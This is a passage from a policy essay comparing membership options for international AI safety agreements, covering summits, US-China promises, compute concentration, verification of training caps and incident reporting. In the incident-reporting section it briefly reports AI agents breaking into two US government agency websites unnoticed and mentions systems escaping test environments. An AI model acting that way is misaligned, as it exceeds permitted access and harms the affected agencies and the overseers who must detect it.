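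China's choices fit the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments well. It endorsed the three general texts but neither of the two that asked governments to do something specific. Its absence from the testing statement is weaker evidence than its refusal in Seoul, because it was not part of the group that agreed on the testing statement.

American positions have depended more on who is president than on how a text is worded. The Biden administration endorsed the specific texts. The Trump administration refused the vague Paris text, with Vice-President JD Vance telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, but accepted the vague Delhi text a year later. The United Kingdom stayed out in Paris partly because it found the statement too thin on global governance and national security. A government can therefore hold out because a text is too weak, as fifty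 states did over cluster munitions in 2011.

The hosts also shifted the focus of the talks. France wanted to discuss investment and the public interest, and India wanted to discuss access for poorer countries, so the later texts would probably have contained less about safety even if nobody had objected. We cannot use the five endorsement lists to separate the effect of reluctant states from the effect of the hosts' own priorities. We also cannot compare how well governments complied, because the texts required almost nothing of them. The lists show what governments were willing to endorse at the time.

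Inviting China to Bletchley produced one useful result. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China. A shared account of the evidence falls far short of a rule, but negotiators on autonomous weapons worked for a decade without even an agreed description of their subject.

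### A small network for testing

Several governments set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit to test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco to launch an international network of these institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, and early in 2025 it created its own body for international exchanges on AI safety.

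A small group of friendly governments has advantages for this kind of work. Testers may need to share methods for getting dangerous information out of a model, which they would hesitate to give to a rival. The members could also start without a treaty.

The main difficulty came from inside the group. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network replaced "safety" in its own name with measurement, evaluation and science. Technical work can continue under the new names, but choosing members that agree today doesn't protect against a change of policy after an election in one of them. This matters most when that member is home to the leading companies.

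### Declarations on military AI

The Council of Europe's members left defence out of their convention, and governments took up military AI elsewhere. Apart from the talks on autonomous weapons, the main effort has been a series of conferences on the responsible use of military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a general call to action that about 60 countries supported, including the United States and China.

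In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number of governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States supported it, but China did not. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did.

The series lost China in its second round and the United States in its third. The texts had become more detailed, which may explain China's decision. The American withdrawal again followed a change of president.

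The United States had also written its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, with provisions on testing, training and senior review. More than 50 states have endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China and Russia have not. The declaration required little of the United States, which based it largely on its existing policy. The CCW's 1996 limits on mines were easy for Washington to accept for the same reason.

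### Everyone inside at the United Nations

The UN, by contrast, admitted every government. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution covers only non-military uses.

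The mandate was so modest that no state had much reason to block the process, but the United States turned against it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the UN that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

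That objection would have stopped the panel if the decision had required consensus. Because the decision was made by vote, the panel kept its members but lacked the support of the country whose companies hold much of the information it needs. The panel can work from published research, but it cannot make a company or a government show it anything else.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The most prominent promises are those the United States and China made directly to each other, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 and at a summit in Shenzhen in November. The September promises are in writing, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts.

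According to both the American and Chinese texts, the two countries will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The texts differ on small points. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", the term that Trump prefers, where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term, but *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also kept the old one.

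Most of what came out of Shenzhen was spoken.

| Promise | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | September | Written, by both governments |
| A channel for incidents | September | Written, by both governments |
| Guardrails for AI | November | Trump's remarks |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | November | Interview with the US Treasury secretary |

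Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without settling what the term meant.

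The military promise comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

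Two years earlier, in Lima, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. That promise was narrow, but each side could quote it to the other. Bessent's version covers far more, but the only source China could quote is an American official's interview. The word "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to having designed the system.

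It is also hard to say which state is the holdout in these talks. In September Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). But China had stayed out of the specific texts at Bletchley and Seoul, so it may become less enthusiastic once there is a detailed draft. A government that is behind also has reason to favour limits on the leader. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, so it was still trying to slow China down while promising to cooperate with it.

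Both governments could agree to the incident channel in writing because it limits neither side's companies nor its armies. It may still be useful, since without it either side might mistake an accident for an attack. The published text does not define an incident or require either government to report one.

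## Choosing the members of an AI safety agreement

A binding AI safety agreement would require more of governments than the incident channel and exchange of views that the United States and China promised each other in 2026. Weapons treaties are a good guide to who should join only where AI resembles a weapon. The resemblance depends on who can build the most capable systems, how fast others follow, whether members could detect a breach, and whether one non-member could cancel the benefit of the members' restraint.

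### Who can build the strongest systems

Developers train AI models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, so computing power is the closest thing AI has to a stockpile. Epoch AI's data collection *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The American share is still growing, with the country receiving 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

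Few countries can build advanced AI, so it is closer to nuclear weapons in 1968 than to landmines, which more than 50 states have made. But most AI chips belong to companies, unlike the warheads, which governments owned. Five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a government that signed a limit would have to impose it on some of its largest firms.

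Several smaller places also have influence because AI chips cannot be made without them. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China has leverage because it supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90 percent of the rare earths they need, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

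| Place | What others need from it |
|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, the strongest models and most of the data centres |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of almost every leading AI chip |
| Netherlands | The only machines that can print the most advanced chips |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips use |
| Japan | Chipmaking materials and equipment |
| China | Most of the rare earths used in chipmaking |

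Hosting a company's headquarters or its operations is not enough to give a government control of the supply. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where a company has its headquarters and where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the supply chain, but only one position is in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are in Vietnam.

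### How fast others follow

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

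Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for general ability in early 2026 and six to seven months for hacking skills in October. All of these gaps are short by the standards of arms control. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb, even with help from spies.

A published model also can't be recalled once people have copied it onto their own machines, whereas members of the mine ban could count and destroy their stocks. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best systems within a year. A treaty meant to keep some ability out of circulation therefore has to apply before anyone builds a model with that ability.

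### Whether members could detect a breach

Inspectors can find large training runs because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 for 16 in 2025), or the equivalent, must keep them in a monitored facility.

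Sixteen chips running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which explains the choice of 16. But the same chips would need only 73 days to reach 10²³, the draft's limit for further training of existing models. Methods also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about a 27th as many after three years, and the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in under a month.

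The draft therefore restricts research on AI methods as well as training. Research is much harder to check than training, and the plan relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Its main advantage is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

An AI safety agreement would begin without a complete count of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. One percent of that, 6,600 chips, could in principle pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in two days. A hidden warehouse of chips could therefore matter far more to this agreement than a hidden crate of cluster bombs would to the treaty that bans them.

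A rule about what models can do would be even harder to police than one about how much computation went into them. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report that testers cannot yet certify that a model is safe, and that small changes to the wording of a test can change the result.

### What one outsider can do

The mine ban removed tens of millions of mines even though Russia, China and the United States did not join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it. Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one holdout, because a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, would threaten everybody. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries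 stopped without restraining others, the next competitor would need a couple of years to catch up.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten states could build a dangerous system. Each gives up 10 by stopping, and each expects to lose 40 if anyone builds it. If all ten stop, each is 30 better off than if none had. If one carries on, the other nine have given up 10 for nothing. In the earlier example of ten states giving up a weapon, a state did best by staying out and benefiting from the others' restraint. Here, staying out destroys the benefit, so a government that believes in the danger has little reason to free ride, as long as it trusts the others to stop.

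The agreement fails instead when states disagree about the danger. A state that expects to lose only 5 will not give up 10 to prevent that loss, and its refusal makes the other nine's restraint pointless. The nine could pay it 6 to stop and still come out far ahead, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals in China and India. The example leaves out whatever a state might gain by winning the race, which would raise the payment needed.

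If AI turns out to cause ordinary harms, such as accidents and cyberattacks, each state's precautions help a little whatever the others do, and states outside the agreement matter only in proportion to their size. So the right membership depends on which harm a rule is meant to prevent.

### Proposals for a US and Chinese core

The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China and then adds other countries. An executive council of the two would set policy, and a technical body would run the inspections. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve, in person and in writing, each training run above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries lead in AI, that neither would accept a deal it didn't control, and that together they could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI or, if that failed, by imposing sanctions. They concede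 that the United States would lose its lead and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust if both sides agree in advance on warning signs and enforceable brakes. He is responding to the usual objection, that rivals don't trust each other. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* makes a similar case from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow signed arms agreements while competing hard in nuclear technology.

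Mahmood (2026) reads the same history less hopefully in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. He argues that strategic arms treaties worked between equals, or after the weaker side decided it could not win, and that some American policymakers want to extend their lead to two years before they negotiate. If he is right, the United States will put off talks while it is ahead, and China will wait if it expects to catch up.

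### Proposals for an allied coalition

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their hold over chip supplies to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The plan could start with governments that already cooperate, and China would have no veto over it.

Whether an AI safety agreement can work without a holdout state depends on how well chip controls work. Smuggling estimates suggest that some chips get through, but the controls still hurt the countries they target. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that controls can be too tight as well as too loose, since they cut American companies off from foreign customers. It favoured sorting countries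 into tiers and using chips to make deals with states that might side with either the United States or China.

Robert Trager and co-authors made a related proposal in 2023 that would base membership on conduct. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties, and could also deny them chips. The organisation would examine governments, which would regulate their own companies, as international aviation bodies do with national regulators. In principle, China could qualify without joining an American alliance, though the first members would set the standards.

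### Proposals for a pact among middle powers

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its strongest models, less than two weeks after the company had announced wider access for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) treats the episode as a warning to US allies and advises them to find a point in the supply chain that Washington can't do without. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the US or China on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

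Neither is a treaty proposal, and both focus more on access to AI than on limits. A middle-power pact on safety would have to start from existing laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms. They differ on almost everything else, including which models the rules cover. Only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. These countries could probably agree on a common duty to report problems much sooner than on a common limit.

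### Proposals for a universal treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with ideas taken from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a cap that starts at 10²¹ operations. The caps in similar proposals vary widely. Trager and co-authors suggested 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, which is ten thousand times Miotti and Wasil's starting cap.

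Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a conditional treaty rather than a permanent ban. Developers above a threshold of computation would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. But the existing network has no Chinese member and no power to issue orders.

The argument for universal membership is that AI's harms cross borders and that competition between states leads them to neglect safety. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) drew on older international regimes to point out that universal membership slows decisions and makes commitments shallower.

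### Scoring a limit on large training runs

The table scores the four membership options from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) for a treaty that bans training runs above a fixed size. The scores are judgments, meant to make the reasons behind them easy to dispute.

| | US and China | US and allies | Middle powers | All UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Freedom from vetoes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
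| Access for verification | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pull on outsiders | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying power | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The United States and China together account for about 82 percent of the computing power. An allied coalition could cover up to 90 percent, but it scores only 2 for coverage because it would leave out China, the country most likely to catch up. It also scores low for staying power because American companies would have to stop while Chinese ones continued. Any president would be under pressure to leave, for the same reason that Finland and Poland left the mine ban.

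A treaty between only the United States and China would give each a veto, but a universal treaty would in practice do the same, because any limit the General Assembly adopted over either country's objections would fail. Verification would be easier with two members because each badly wants to see inside the other's data centres and has something to offer in exchange. In a treaty with 190 members, American and Chinese companies would resist opening their sites to inspectors who might come from any country.

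Adding up each column overrates some of the weaker options, because durability can't make up for a limit that doesn't cover a leading developer. If an agreement must cover both countries, only the options in the first and last columns qualify, and the two-country agreement is clearly the better of them.

### Scoring a duty to report incidents

Members might promise to report serious AI incidents, such as a system breaking out of a test environment or helping someone attack a hospital. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had got into websites of two US government agencies months earlier without the company noticing. The same week, leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen points out that the accord names no public authority to receive reports.

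| | US and China | US and allies | Middle powers | All UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Freedom from vetoes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Access for verification | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pull on outsiders | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staying power | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

The order almost reverses here, because verification depends on how many people might notice something going wrong, and the victims of an incident may live far from the developer. If a company misses a break-in or hides one, the owner of the damaged system can report it, so every extra member helps. A missing member leaves a gap in the information but puts nobody in danger, so a treaty adopted by vote over one government's objection would still be useful.

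The United States and China are a poor choice of members because each would have to disclose its failures to its main rival, and either could leave the arrangement whenever relations worsened.

An agreement among middle powers could cover more AI companies than those based in its member countries. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models sold in Europe, wherever the company is based. Other middle powers could adopt the same rule and pool the reports. They could also share warnings only with members, so that countries would have to join to receive them.

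The last two columns differ by one point, so changing a single score could reverse their order. It would be sensible for middle powers to start the treaty and keep it open to all states. The UN route has wider reach, but the United States has already voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### The choices in order

The first step is to decide which states the agreement needs, because the other choices depend on it. A training limit needs the United States and China, and soon afterwards the places that make chips. One of these is Taiwan, which can't easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the approach used for nuclear weapons, where Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States. Incident reporting doesn't depend on any single state, so no state should be able to delay it.

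The decision rule matters most where doing nothing does harm. In the MIRI draft, the council can act only if both governments agree, and either can veto the technical body. Its director may tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. So when the two governments disagree, the old limit stands, even though it becomes looser every year as training methods improve. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that the limit falls by two-thirds each year unless both governments agree to keep it, and a veto would then protect the treaty instead of weakening it.

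Under the draft, the council approves surprise inspections by consensus, which seems to let either government block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. With only two council members, the equivalent would be a right for each to inspect the other a fixed number of times a year.

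Equal duties burden some states more than others. A single cap on training would constrain the United States more than China, because the United States has about seven times as much computing power and could lose its lead. Unequal caps would formalize that lead. Mahmood says no agreement between unequal powers has ever held back either side's development of a critical technology, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is close to a counterexample. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, resented it, and gave notice to quit in 1934. An equal cap with inspection rights for both sides is probably easier to sustain than unequal caps. States that train no large models could accept lighter duties, such as tracking chips and reporting incidents, without weakening anyone else's.

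The Montreal Protocol's method of counting shares does not work as an entry threshold for an AI agreement. The United States alone would meet a requirement of two-thirds of the world's computing power, and enough other countries could join it to reach even 85 percent without China. Only a figure above 90 percent would guarantee that both countries had joined, and at that level several smaller states could cause delay. It is simpler to require ratification by the United States and China by name, which carries little risk if they have written the text together, as the superpowers had with the NPT. An incident treaty could take effect after any ten or fifteen ratifications.

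Members should penalise outsiders for what they do, not for failing to sign. Members of an agreement to limit training could refuse chips to any country that did not allow monitoring, and offer approved AI services to those that did. The rule would have to cover rented computing power as well as hardware shipments. Epoch AI notes that present American controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres abroad, so a ban on shipments alone would leave a large gap. For an agreement on incident reporting, access to the shared warnings is probably enough incentive to take part.

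The usual three or six months' notice of withdrawal is too short for an AI agreement. If a rival is only a few months behind, a government could prepare in secret, give notice and start training a forbidden model before the others had agreed on a response. Notice should be longer, and monitoring of chips should continue after a state leaves, at least for hardware it obtained as a member. North Korea's exit from the NPT shows the danger, since it later tested nuclear weapons. Leaving an incident treaty does much less harm, and easy exit might encourage more governments to join.

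### Objections

Two governments would decide how far all others may develop a technology that affects everyone. Görgen describes the governments of poorer countries as bystanders while American companies and the White House settle the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that their council can admit more members and that a small one can act quickly. That answers the practical part of the complaint, but the other governments would still need some power over the agreement. The NPT's original 25-year term is a good model. If a training limit ran for ten years and then needed a majority of all members to renew it, the two leading governments would have to show results to keep it.

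A related worry is that a limit would lock in the lead of the countries that are ahead. India made this objection to the NPT. It applies less strongly here because a cap on training would bind the leaders too, but they would still keep their data centres, their existing models and their power to cut off foreign users, as allies of the United States learned in June. The treaty could give members a right of access to approved models that the two leaders could not withdraw for political reasons. That promise might not survive a serious quarrel, but it would be better than the present arrangement, which includes no such promise.

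The most damaging objection to including holdouts is delay. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took 13 years just to agree to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that fast progress may be possible only after a crisis. The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of this, and led to a voluntary accord that no regulator enforces. When several leaders called for restraint at the UN that September, Aguirre, writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement* (2026), welcomed their words but said the urgency required practical solutions.

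Governments could negotiate the two agreements separately. Willing governments could begin reporting incidents without waiting for Washington and Beijing, and their reports might persuade a sceptical government that the danger is real. The weakest-link example suggests that such scepticism is the main obstacle to a limit. Scher and colleagues also propose moving in stages from transparency measures to the full halt, and having a text ready for when leaders want one. A modest treaty might let governments claim they have dealt with the problem, though the weak landmine protocol of 1996 did not prevent the total ban.
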